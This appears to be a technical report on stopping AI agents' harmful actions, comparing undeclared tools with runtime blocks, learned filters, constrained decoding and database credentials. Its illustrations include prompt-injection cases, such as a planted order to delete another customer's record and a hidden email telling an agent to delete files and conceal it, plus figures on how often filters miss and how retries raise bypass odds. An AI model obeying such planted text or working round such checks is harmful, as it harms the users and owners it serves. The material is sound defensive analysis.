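# Undeclared actions and blocked actions: two ways to stop an AI agent from doing something

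## How an agent's text becomes an action, and two ways to stop it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the operations specified in the model's output. The model only produces text. When an agent refunds an order or sends an email, ordinary program code reads a request that the model generated in a fixed format, then issues the refund or sends the email. Everything the agent does in the world passes through that code, so most designers try to stop harmful actions there.

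A designer can prevent an agent from taking an action by leaving that action out of the software, so that no request from the model can trigger it. The designer can also keep the action in the software and add a check that refuses requests for it. The two methods can look the same from outside, since in both cases the agent asks and nothing happens. But they depend on different things working correctly, and this matters most when someone is trying to make the agent misbehave.

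### The path of a call

With each request to the model, the developer's program sends descriptions of the available operations, usually called tools. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, a tool declaration consists mainly of a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema that defines its parameters. OpenAI's software inserts these declarations into the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model), so the model receives them as text, in a syntax used in its training.

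The model can answer in prose or write a call, which is a tool's name with arguments filled in:

`{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042"}}`

The model's call is still only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The developer's program passes the call to a dispatcher, the code that looks up the function's name and runs the matching function. OpenAI's sample dispatcher, about a dozen lines long, has one branch for `get_weather`, one for `send_email`, and a last branch that raises the error "Unknown function" for any other name. The program then adds the function's result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes either another call or a final answer. The model receives only the function's declaration and result, never its code. For a few tools, such as web search, the provider's servers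 run the code, but the model's role is the same.

The list of tools can change. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a server returns its current tools on request, and these may vary over time and with the permissions sent with the request. The *declared set* of a session therefore means all the operations that the software between the model and the world will recognise during that session. If the list in the model's prompt differs from the dispatcher's, the dispatcher's list determines what can happen.

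### A shop assistant reads a hostile message

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer its customers. The agent has three tools: `find_order` looks up an order, `refund_order` pays the money back, and `reply_to_customer` sends a message. A customer writes to ask about a late parcel. The same message also contains an instruction for the agent to delete another customer's record before it replies, written to look like a notice from the shop's data protection team.

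A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in content that an agent reads, meant to make the agent act for the attacker. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The agent's owner doesn't have to make a mistake for this to happen. In an example from UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a user asks an agent to summarise new mail. One email looks like a missed-delivery notice but contains text, which the mail program doesn't display, telling the agent to delete as many files as it can and not mention it.

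Misuse is a different problem because the harmful request comes from the agent's own user. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from AgentHarm, a set of test tasks for agents, in which the user asks for a forged passport. In the shop, the equivalent might be a clerk who tells the assistant to refund a friend's orders. A detector of planted instructions has nothing to find in these cases, but a restriction on the action itself still applies, whoever is asking.

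Suppose the injection works and the model writes a call to `delete_customer`. The shop's software has no such operation. The dispatcher compares the name with the three it has, finds no match and returns an error, so the record is not deleted. The developer did not have to foresee this attack, and no component had to recognise the message as hostile. The model may still falsely tell the customer that the record is gone, or write a damaging call to `refund_order` instead.

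Suppose instead that the developer had added `delete_customer`, because staff need it to close accounts, and had put a filter in front of it. The same call now names a working function, so it will delete the record unless the filter stops it. Whether the filter stops this particular call depends on what kind of filter it is.

### Unexpressible and blocked actions

An action is *unexpressible* for an agent if no call or combination of calls in the declared set denotes it. An action is *blocked* if the agent can write a call that denotes it, but a check refuses that call at runtime.

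The definition's wording about combinations is important because deletion can be expressible even without a tool named `delete_customer`. If the shop's developer also gave the agent a command line, for which Anthropic publishes a ready-made declaration called `bash`, the agent might be able to delete a record with one line of text in the argument of a permitted call. The definition concerns effects, and a list of tool names may be a poor guide to the effects an agent can produce.

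Developers can also leave individual parameters of a tool undeclared. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the developer can declare a `submit_refund` tool with no parameters and let the code supply the order number. The model can still request a refund, but it can't request one for somebody else's order because the call has no field for an order number.

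Ji (2026), in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, gives the distinction a formal counterpart. Ji works with action theories, logical descriptions of how actions change a world. Such a theory has a vocabulary of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of laws, some of which have the form "nonexecutable $a$ if $\varphi$". An action $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$ is blocked in a state $s$ exactly when the theory contains such a law and its condition holds:

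$$\mathsf{Blocked}(a,s) \iff \exists \varphi:\ (\text{nonexecutable } a \text{ if } \varphi) \text{ is a law, and } s \models \varphi$$

The enabled actions are the members of $\mathcal{A}$ that are not blocked. An action outside $\mathcal{A}$ is neither enabled nor blocked, because the theory has no term for it and so no law can refer to it. Unloading a module removes its actions from the vocabulary. If a program only disables a tool, the action stays defined, but a condition makes it non-executable.

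Under the formula, blocking depends on the state, so a changed flag or a new approval can unblock an action without changing the vocabulary. Absence from the vocabulary is sturdier, though not absolute. Ji treats loading a module as an action, so an agent that can load modules can gain actions its initial vocabulary lacked, and those actions were never fully unexpressible for that agent. Ji also notes that a fixed vocabulary with conditions on availability can encode the same changes, and that for runs of bounded length an ordinary causal theory represents the same executions. The distinction is therefore about how a system is built and what could go wrong with it, since two systems on opposite sides of it may behave identically.

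An instruction in the system message such as "never delete customer records" neither removes the delete call nor adds a check outside the model. Hong and colleagues point to an airline agent in τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken because the rule against it appeared only in the prompt. Better models help. In Hong and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but the rule would still work only if the model followed it.

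### Learned filters and deterministic gates

People use the word "filter" for two mechanisms that fail in different ways, and much of the argument over filters goes astray here.

A *learned filter* is a trained model that scores a text or a call and refuses it above a threshold. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, writes such a judge as

$$\hat{\pi}(\tau, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(\tau,a) \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

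where $a$ is the proposed action, $\tau$ the history of what the agent has already done, $s$ the score and $\theta$ the threshold. An output of 1 marks the action as a violation. A lower threshold catches more harmful calls and also stops more harmless ones, and as long as the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold gets every case right.

A *deterministic gate* is fixed code that allows or refuses a call by exact rules, with no trained model making the decision. Some gates can also substitute a safer action for the proposed one. In Ray's running example, an assistant sends emails and transfers money under three policies: it must not email personal information to anyone off an approved list, it must not let a day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap, and it must send nothing once the user has revoked its access. Code can enforce the cap with addition and a comparison, and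 the revocation with a flag. For the email policy, code can check the recipient against the list, but deciding whether the body contains personal information requires interpreting the text, and Ray leaves that decision to a fallible judge.

Ray uses "gate" more broadly than this report does, to mean any code that makes the final decision, including code that takes a judge's score as input. Such code inherits the judge's mistakes even if the rest of it is exact, so this report counts it as part of a learned filter. Hong and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between neural and symbolic guardrails, and they classify products by how they work rather than how they are labeled. They classify NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit with programmable rules, as neural because judge models take part when it runs. They also classify GuardAgent as neural because a language model writes its guard code.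 That seems right when a model writes new code for each decision. But if a model drafted the code once and a person then reviewed and froze it, the code is a deterministic gate, though it may contain a bad rule.

In the shop example, a learned filter would read the customer's message and the call to `delete_customer`, then estimate whether the deletion is legitimate. A hostile customer could reword the message and try again. A deterministic gate could instead require that the session belong to a staff member, which a customer can't change by rewording a message. If the code is correct and every call passes through it, this gate protects the record from the hostile customer about as well as having no delete tool would. The objection that filters are probabilistic is fair for the learned filter but doesn't apply to the gate.

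### The phrase, and an older case from databases

The wording of the contrast comes from *Unexpressible, Not Filtered* (Elkhider, 2026), a preprint that an independent researcher posted on 20 June 2026. Elkhider proposes using a Network Intent Layer instead of probabilistic filters. This software lets an agent propose only operations that a business system has declared, so that an undeclared action, according to the abstract, "is unexpressible, not merely blocked". Elkhider argues that probabilistic filters must sometimes fail because they put "a probabilistic check over a probabilistic policy". That argument applies to learned filters, but it gives no reason to prefer leaving an action undeclared over blocking it with a deterministic gate.

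The contrast is also less stark in practice than the slogan suggests, because fixed code refuses undeclared actions too. According to the project page of NILScript, which Elkhider develops, an undeclared operation is "refused at PROPOSE", the first step of the exchange. The code refuses the operation because it finds no match for it, so it needs no rule about deletion or anything else the developer failed to think of.

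Programmers faced a similar choice long ago with databases. Many web applications look up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a query written in SQL, the standard database language. This allows an attack called SQL injection. Suppose the query asks for the account balance where the user name equals the typed text, and the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`. The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name early, and the rest becomes part of the query's logic. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the database returns everyone's balance.

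One remedy is escaping, in which the program searches the input for dangerous characters and neutralises them before building the query. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, strongly discourages this. Its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* calls escaping "frail compared to other defenses" and says it is not guaranteed to prevent every injection. OWASP instead recommends the parameterised query, in which the program defines the whole query first, with a placeholder for the name, and passes in the typed text afterwards. Given the same attack, the database looks for a user whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and presumably finds none. The program does not have to detect or alter the hostile text, because the query's structure is already fixed and the database can only treat the text as a name.

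Escaping resembles a filter, while a parameterised query gives the attacker no way to express a command. Some parts of a query, such as table names, cannot be placeholders. For these, OWASP suggests code that maps each expected value to a table name written in the program and raises an exception for anything else, which is even closer to how an agent's dispatcher works. Like a dispatcher, these methods still allow misuse of legal values. An attacker can swap one legal value for another and request someone else's record without any injection, which is one reason OWASP also tells developers to keep the application's privileges to a minimum.

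### Why the model's input has no placeholder

David C's post mostly argues that current models have no equivalent of the parameterised query for prompts that would fix the developer's instructions first and then pass in the customer's message only as data. Parameterised queries work because a database engine processes instructions and data differently. A language model instead predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. The UT Austin slides describe the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens".

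In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) set out what a system needs in order to separate commands from data. It must classify each input as one or the other by the channel it arrived through, not by what it looks like. The classification must be checkable before anything runs, and the attacker's text must not be able to change it. No input classed as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. Processors meet this standard for memory by checking a permission attached to each region, rather than the region's contents, to decide whether they may execute what is there. A prompt that joins instructions and customer mail in one stream does not meet it. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that if a system tells commands from data only by the content of such a stream, some attacker's text will pass for a command with non-zero probability.

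They give only a sketch of a proof, and "non-zero" could mean one attempt in two or one in a billion. The result rules out a guaranteed defence but doesn't establish how good a defence can get. Developers can lower the rate of successful attacks by marking which parts of a prompt are data, stripping forged markers from incoming mail, and training models to prioritise the real instructions. But the marker is still a signal that the model has learnt to weigh, whereas a database always treats the contents of a placeholder as data. David C writes only that prompt injection *may* never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

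Designers therefore enforce the separation at the model's output instead of its input. Trusted and hostile text are mixed in the input and can't be reliably sorted, but the output can be a short structured call, which code can check without reading the customer's text. David C recommends deterministic safeguards like this, with no language model in them, over trying to keep malicious text away from the model. His advice covers both withholding a tool and gating it.

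Bhattarai and Vu state a single guarantee that covers both undeclared and blocked actions. Their design has a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of action types and a fixed function $\sigma$ that takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If $\sigma$ is correct and every action passes through it, then nothing the model writes can cause an action outside $\mathcal{A}$, or an action that $\sigma$ denies. The theorem nearly restates its own conditions, but it does give undeclared actions and deterministically blocked ones the same protection under the same conditions. It covers only what the software executes. The shop's assistant could still write, in its reply or in a note to staff, that somebody ought to delete the customer's record, and a person might then do it.

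## Where a call to an undeclared action stops

The hostile message in the shop example contains a request to delete another customer's record, but the agent has no tool that deletes anything. The attempt can fail in four places. The model may never write the call, because nothing in its prompt describes such a tool. The software that picks the model's next token may rule the call out. The dispatcher may find no function with that name. Or a function may run and then fail, because the program has no permission to delete records. A real system may have only one or two of these stops, and each depends on different assumptions.

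### The tool is missing from the prompt

Leaving `delete_customer` out of the prompt makes a call to it less likely but doesn't prevent one. A model generates a name token by token, so it can produce one that appears in no declaration. In an injection, the attacker can put the name in the message, so the model can copy it.

Models also invent tools when no attacker is involved. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) took 296 tools, wrote requests that only the matching tool could answer, such as asking for the current time in a particular village, and then withheld that tool. The prompt listed either no tools or one irrelevant tool. A language model judged whether each response correctly stated that no suitable tool was available. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, failed on 34.8% of requests with no tools and 54.7% with an irrelevant tool. After reinforcement learning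 that rewarded it for reasoning and then calling tools, those rates rose to 90.2% and 100%. Similar training without the reasoning step raised them only to 41.4% and 63.6%.

These models are old, and their failure rates vary widely. Qwen3-32B failed on only 5.1% of the requests with no tools, or 8.8% with its reasoning mode on. A response could also fail by making up both a function and its output.

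Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They gave models about 1,000 requests, each with a correct tool in the list, and then renamed that tool (for instance, from `book_flight` to `trip_reservation`) without changing its description or arguments. The table shows the share of requests on which each model picked a wrong or non-existent tool.

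| Model | Original name | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% |

The measure counts calls to real but unsuitable tools along with calls to non-existent ones, so each figure is only an upper limit on the rate of invented names. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off. Still, a typical error after a tool was renamed was to keep calling it by its old name.

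Qi and colleagues explain this as a kind of habit. They removed the tool list and sampled six smaller models ten times on each request. The most common tool name accounted for 61% to 78% of the samples on average, depending on the model. They then supplied a list in which the suitable tool had an unexpected name and a rewritten description. LLaMA-3.1-8B chose wrongly on 18.3% of the requests where its habit was weakest and on 79.0% of those where it was strongest. When the listed tool matched the habit, the error rate stayed near 5% regardless of the habit's strength. A model would probably guess a plain name like `delete_customer`, so a developer who retires a tool should expect calls to it and should remove the function as well as the declaration.

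A tool can also be missing from the prompt and still be available. OpenAI's tool search lets an application hold back rarely used tools until the model searches for them. This saves tokens and helps accuracy, and OpenAI suggests starting each turn with fewer than 20 functions. But if the shop defers `delete_customer`, the agent can still find, load and call it. The tool is in the declared set from the start, even though the first prompt doesn't mention it.

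### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding makes some calls impossible to write. Ordinarily, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and code called the sampler draws the next token from that distribution. With constrained decoding, the provider's software first compiles the tool declarations into a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a valid call. Before each draw, the sampler discards every token that would break these rules and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

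Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far, and $p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ the model's probability for the next token $v$. Let $A(y_{<t})$ be the set of tokens after which the text could still be completed into something the grammar permits. The sampler draws from

$$q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{u \in A(y_{<t})} p(u \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } v \in A(y_{<t}) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

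The customer's message is part of $x$, so it can shift $p$ by any amount. But it can't change which tokens are in $A$ at a given point, because that depends only on the grammar and the text already written. A forbidden token therefore has a probability of exactly zero, however the attacker words the message.

Suppose the model has just written the opening of a call, `{"name": "`, and the injection has worked, so the model assigns a high probability to a deletion. Suppose also that each word below is a single token.

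| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `delete` | 0.90 | 0 |
| `refund` | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| `find` | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| `reply` | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.10, so the sampler divides each token's probability by 0.10. A deletion is now impossible, but the probability of a refund has risen from 6% to 60%. If the sampler draws `refund`, the only valid way to finish the name is `_order`, which gets probability 1 even if the model had given another token a higher probability. The mask removes the forbidden action without making the model stop, so the model can call for an unwanted refund instead of a deletion.

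The model can decline before it starts a call only if it is allowed to answer in prose. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* documents one mode that restricts the model to function calls and another that allows either a call or ordinary prose. In the first mode, the shop's agent would have to call one of its three tools whatever message it received. A developer who needs that mode could declare a harmless extra tool, perhaps `hand_to_staff`, for the model to call when it would otherwise decline.

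Providers also constrain different parts of the call. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, setting `strict: true` on a tool guarantees that the arguments match its schema and that the name is one of those provided. In mistral.rs, an open-source program that runs models, the same setting constrains only the arguments, and only once the model has called a strict tool, according to its documentation, *Strict tool calling*. OpenAI also describes its guarantee in terms of the arguments. It has a separate setting for names, `allowed_tools`, which restricts calls to a subset of the tools in the prompt. The other declarations stay in the prompt so that it is identical between requests and cheaper to process. The model can therefore read about a tool that it isn't allowed to call.

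Strict mode may also be off without the developer noticing. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface leaves it off by default. The newer Responses interface tries to convert each schema to strict form. If it can't, it falls back to best-effort calling and marks the tool `strict: false` in its response.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists several exceptions that apply even with the mode on. A response that reaches its length limit may break off mid-structure, and a refusal by the model takes precedence over the schema. The output may also capitalise a listed value differently, so a program shouldn't rely on capitalisation to tell two permitted values apart. A request can contain at most 20 strict tools.

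These grammars don't support numerical bounds, which is the most important limitation for the shop. A schema can require a refund amount to be a number, but not to be at most 50. If only a few amounts are acceptable, the developer can list them. Otherwise ordinary code has to check the amount after the model has written the call. Anthropic also notes that constraining a model's final answer with a grammar does not constrain its tool calls.

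A grammar achieves little if one of its fields accepts free text. OpenAI's guide includes a tool, `code_exec`, that runs whatever Python code the model writes, so a call containing code that deletes something would be valid. Developers can attach a narrower grammar to such a field, though OpenAI warns that complex grammars may cause errors or lead to strange output. The guide also recommends designing schemas so that invalid states are "unrepresentable". Its example of what to avoid is a light switch with separate `on` and `off` parameters, which lets the model ask for both at once.

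Constrained decoding was introduced to make output reliable, and the published measurements mostly concern the output's form. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that when the feature launched in 2024, a GPT-4o model using it matched complex schemas in 100% of test cases, while an older GPT-4 model without it managed under 40%. Part of that gain came from extra training. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) measured the share of requests on which a model made at least one tool call, and found that some models stopped calling tools altogether under structured-output constraints. That would prevent a deletion, but it would also leave the shop's customers without their refunds.

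### The dispatcher's lookup

If the model writes a call to `delete_customer`, the dispatcher doesn't find that name in its table of functions, so nothing runs. This holds no matter what led the model to write the name, and it doesn't require the cooperation of the model's provider. It assumes that the table contains only the functions the session is supposed to have.

Some ordinary programming habits break that assumption. To save effort, a developer may have the dispatcher search a whole file for a function with the requested name. The dispatcher can then find undeclared functions too, so the developer has in effect declared every function in the file, probably without meaning to.

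A similar gap can occur when different users share a server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines one request for listing tools and another for calling them. Since the list may depend on the caller's permissions, the shop's server could show `delete_customer` to staff and omit it for customers. But if the server then looks up every call in the same table without checking permissions, it will run the hidden tool for anyone whose agent calls it by name. Websites have the same flaw when an administrator page has no public link but opens for anyone who types its address. The protocol requires servers to implement "proper access controls", so a server with this gap breaks the rules, but a developer can easily filter the list and forget to check the calls.

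Models often guess tool names, so an agent might reach a hidden function this way even without an attacker.

The table can also grow. Many agents connect to several servers at once, and their declared set includes every tool those servers offer. If the shop adds an accounting server with its own `delete_customer`, a call that used to fail may now succeed. The Model Context Protocol calls for unique names only within each server, and suggests adding a prefix for each server when a program combines them. The prefix keeps tools with the same name from being confused, but the agent can still call the accounting server's deletion tool under its longer name.

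### A process without the credentials

Every earlier stop can fail if someone left the old function in the code, the model names it, and the function sends a delete command to the database. The database still checks which account sent the command. If the agent's program runs under an account that can read orders and record refunds but can't delete customers, the database rejects the command.

The fourth stop, at the database, acts on the effect of a call, whereas the prompt, the grammar and the dispatcher act on its form. A deletion written into the argument of a command-line tool could get past those three, because the tool's name and arguments would be valid, but the database would still reject it. The agent can express the deletion here but is blocked from carrying it out, yet this stop is the broadest of the four.

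In one task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle customer records and appointments, the user asked the agent to cancel an appointment it had no right to cancel. All 16 systems in the comparison had the cancellation tool available when the request came in. The agents called it 19 times, and the backend refused every call because of who owned the appointment, so the appointment was never cancelled. Three of the models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, never made the call. In 57% of the benchmark's runs on tasks with restricted tools, the agent had a restricted tool's name in its inventory at some point, although some of those tools were restricted only for particular arguments.

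The credentials provide this protection only if the account's permissions are narrow, and narrowing them is often harder than removing a tool. Permissions in databases and payment systems may be coarser than the tools built on them, so a key that can issue refunds may also be able to make other payments. An account that can edit customer records can do nearly as much damage as one that can delete them. The agent must also have no access to other credentials, such as an administrator's password in a file it can read from the command line.

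The same caution applies to identifiers that a server gives to the model. A server might return a basket number for the model to use in later calls. The Model Context Protocol advises servers that authenticate their callers not to treat knowing the number as permission to use the basket, so these servers should check the caller's authorisation on every call.

### The Network Intent Layer

The Network Intent Layer, Elkhider's proposal, turns the dispatcher's lookup into a protocol. To use it, the shop would write an adapter, a program that sits between the agent and the shop's own systems. On request, the adapter returns a list of the verbs it supports and the targets they apply to, a target being a type of record such as a customer or an invoice. According to NILScript's documentation, every change to the data then goes through these steps:

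1. **Propose.** The agent names a verb and its arguments. The adapter returns a preview and changes nothing. It refuses an unknown verb here, along with a known verb whose target doesn't exist in the shop's systems.
2. **Approve.** Someone accepts the proposal. The NILScript launch page describes this as a human decision.
3. **Commit.** The adapter makes the change and returns the result, with a reference for reversing it.
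4. **Rollback.** If the change was a mistake, the adapter previews a reversal, which also needs approval before it takes effect.

Each verb is labelled reversible, compensable (another action can offset it) or irreversible, and NILScript's test suite checks the label against the adapter's behaviour. Reading data is a plain query that doesn't pass through these steps, so an injection that aims to extract information never reaches the approval step unless it needs a write to send the information out.

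The refusal at the propose step is a runtime check, but unlike a learned filter, it doesn't have to judge anything the attacker wrote. To get past it, an attacker needs an error in the shop's list of verbs or in the code that reads the list. Forgetting to declare a verb only stops the agent from doing something useful, while forgetting a rule in a list of prohibitions leaves a harmful action available.

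In *Unexpressible, Not Filtered*, Elkhider argues that this design shrinks the security perimeter from every step of the agent's reasoning to a single boundary, or from $O(n)$ to $O(1)$. This makes the system simpler to review. But the notation doesn't count the operations that the boundary lets through, so a protocol with a thousand operations is still $O(1)$ even though it gives an attacker many operations to misuse.

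The current version of NILScript makes this a practical concern. It adds generic operations that create, read, update and delete records of any type the adapter exposes, so developers don't have to write a verb for each type. If the shop's adapter exposes 40 types of record, the three generic write operations allow 120 kinds of change, none of which anyone considered individually. One of them is deleting a customer. The shop may have avoided writing a `delete_customer` verb, but `resource.delete` on the customer target is the same action.

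The agent can then express the deletion, but it is blocked until somebody approves it, so the protection depends on that person reading the preview properly. NILScript can reverse a generic deletion by recreating the record, but this won't necessarily undo what other systems did in response to the deletion. The shop can avoid these problems by exposing fewer targets or declaring specific verbs, but it then gives up the convenience of generic operations. NILScript reports zero unauthorised writes on a prompt-injection benchmark, but also describes itself as a young standard that is "not yet battle-tested at merchant scale".

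### Does a denial invite another attempt?

*Why "Deny" is Dangerous*, a post from CLI Agent Harness, a project that builds a control layer for agents, argues that an absent tool is safer than a denied one. According to the post, a proxy's reply that an action is forbidden reveals that the ability exists, and the model then looks for another way to use it. In the post's example, an agent has a general database tool, and when the proxy refuses one destructive command, the agent tries a different one. The project's own software leaves undeclared tools out of the prompt. If the model calls one anyway, the software classifies the action as absent before consulting any policy, which supposedly leaves an attacker with no signal to work from.

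The example changes both the agent's tools and the wording of the error. In the denied case, the agent has a tool that accepts any database command, and in the absent case it doesn't have that tool. The agent in the absent case is certainly safer, but the wording of the error has little to do with it. If the database tool in the denied case returned "unknown command" instead of "forbidden", the agent could still try another command.

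An "unknown tool" error also shows the model that the name doesn't work, and the model may try a different one. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that agents which had selected a wrong tool could often recognise the mistake and pick a suitable one. Their success rate fell by less than 8%, compared with more than 12% in most cases where the error was in the arguments. These tasks involved no attacker, so a user would want the agent to recover. But an agent acting on a planted instruction would presumably be just as persistent.

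The way the standard software treats errors gives some support to the post's view. The Model Context Protocol classifies a call to an unknown tool as a protocol error, a type it describes as less likely to be fixable by models. Programs may show these errors to the model. Refusals based on a business rule are tool execution errors, which programs *should* show to the model so that it can correct itself and retry with adjusted parameters. Some denials are therefore designed to invite another attempt. In practice, the distinction has not always been clear. A developer with the GitHub name DePasqualeOrg reported that the protocol's Python software returned unknown-tool errors in the format meant for execution errors, which would show them to the model too.

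There is little direct evidence of what agents do after a call is refused. The cancellation task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* produced 19 refused calls across 16 systems. At least three systems had no refused calls, so some agent probably tried again after a refusal, but the count doesn't show whether it changed the call. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies only the reply to a refused call and keeps the tools, the attack and the backend fixed. No such experiment seems to have been published.

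In the meantime, the effect of a retry depends mainly on what stands behind the reply. If a learned filter misses a given harmful call with probability $p$, and each rewording counts as an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 20 attempts, that comes to about 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but repeated attempts clearly raise the chance of getting past a filter that makes mistakes. With a lookup in a fixed table, $p$ is zero for every undeclared name, so retrying doesn't help. A deterministic gate also gives the same answer to the same call while the state is unchanged. Retrying helps there only if some other permitted call has the same effect, and leaving the tool undeclared wouldn't prevent that either, because the agent could still make the other call.

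The wording of a denial can still matter because some messages reveal more than others. "Unknown tool" adds little to what the model's prompt already implies, but "refunds above £50 need a manager" reveals the exact limit. An attacker who can read the agent's replies might use that limit in a later conversation. In an attack by email, the attacker may never see the replies, in which case the denial reveals the limit only to the model.

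Vague errors also have drawbacks. A customer who honestly wants an account closed is better served if the agent is told that deletion requires a member of staff and can pass the request on. An agent that receives only an unexplained error may give up, try something unsuitable, or report a deletion that never happened.

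## How learned filters and text rules decide, and why they miss

If the shop keeps `delete_customer` because staff need it, something has to distinguish legitimate deletions from planted ones. A learned filter estimates which kind a call is, and a text rule compares the call with patterns written in advance. Both let some harmful calls through, for different reasons.

### From a call to a verdict

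Anthropic has described the learned filter in its coding agent, Claude Code, in some detail. In the agent's auto mode, this filter approves or refuses actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a call passes through these steps:

1. Fixed code lets through tools that can't change anything, edits inside the project folder, and calls that match the user's own allow rules.
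2. For any other call, the software assembles the filter's input from the user's messages and the agent's calls. It leaves out the agent's prose and everything the tools returned.
3. A language model reads this input with a list of things to block, and answers "block" or "allow" in a single token. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
4. If the answer is "block", the model reads the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides.
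5. If it still decides to block, the software refuses the call and gives the agent the reason.

This filter gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, so the instruction to err towards blocking does the job of a low threshold.

What the filter is shown matters as much as which model it uses. Injections usually arrive in a tool's output, so hiding that output from the filter keeps the attacker's text away from it. Hiding the agent's prose prevents the agent from persuading the filter to allow an action. But the filter then can't tell whether a job number that the user never mentioned came from a real query or was made up by the agent. Anthropic also tried showing the filter only the agent's calls. That version missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

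### Two kinds of error

A filter's *miss rate*, $\beta$, is the share of harmful calls that it allows. Its *false-alarm rate*, $\alpha$, is the share of harmless calls that it blocks:

$$\beta = P(\text{allow} \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad \alpha = P(\text{block} \mid \text{harmless})$$

By Anthropic's figures, the filter's quick first answer alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary calls from the company's own staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding the second reading cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

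Ray asks how far a better design could improve both rates at once. The answer depends on what the filter can see. Suppose a filter for the shop's refunds can see only how the customer's message relates to the refund, and that the calls divide as follows:

| What the filter sees | Share of harmful calls | Share of harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| The message never mentions a refund | 60% | 1% |
| The message hints at one | 30% | 9% |
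| The message asks for one | 10% | 90% |

The best rule blocks rows in order of their ratio of harmful to harmless calls, highest first. Blocking only the first row misses 40% of harmful calls and stops 1% of harmless ones. Blocking the first two misses 10% and stops 10%. Blocking every row misses no harmful calls but stops all the harmless ones, so no customer gets a refund. Blocking a row at random some of the time gives results between these points, but no rule that uses only this column can do better.

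Ray's theorem states this in general, using a result that the statisticians Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Let $I$ be the information available before the call runs. For each tolerated miss rate $\beta$, there is a lowest achievable false-alarm rate:

$$\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta) = \min\{\alpha(\varphi) : \varphi \text{ uses only } I,\ \beta(\varphi) \le \beta\}$$

A second model that reads the same input, or a vote among ten such models, may bring a poor filter closer to this curve but can't move it below the curve. New information can lower the curve. If the filter could also see whether the parcel had arrived, each row of the table would split in two, and some of the new rows might separate the calls better.

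The theorem doesn't determine where the curve lies for any real agent. If the filter's input always differed between harmful and harmless calls, the best rule would make no errors. Errors are unavoidable only where the two look the same, as when an honest customer and a dishonest one report a damaged parcel in the same words. Current filters may also perform much worse than their curves allow, so the theorem is no reason to expect them to stop improving.

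### Rare attacks and repeated attacks

Suppose one call in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless calls. A million calls then include 100 attacks, of which the filter stops 99. They also include 999,900 harmless calls, of which it stops 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. Catching the last attack would barely change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise the share to about 17%.

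Something similar seems to happen in practice. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. The agent's own injection filter had flagged roughly 603,000 of them, and the researchers added others that matched simple text patterns. Three larger models then voted on whether each page really contained an injection, and they confirmed 58,036. Even if the filter had flagged all of those, about nine in ten of its alarms were false by this standard.

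How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. A person who has to review a hundred false alarms for each real one will probably stop reading them carefully. In Claude Code's auto mode, a false alarm makes the agent retry, and it usually finds another way to do the task.

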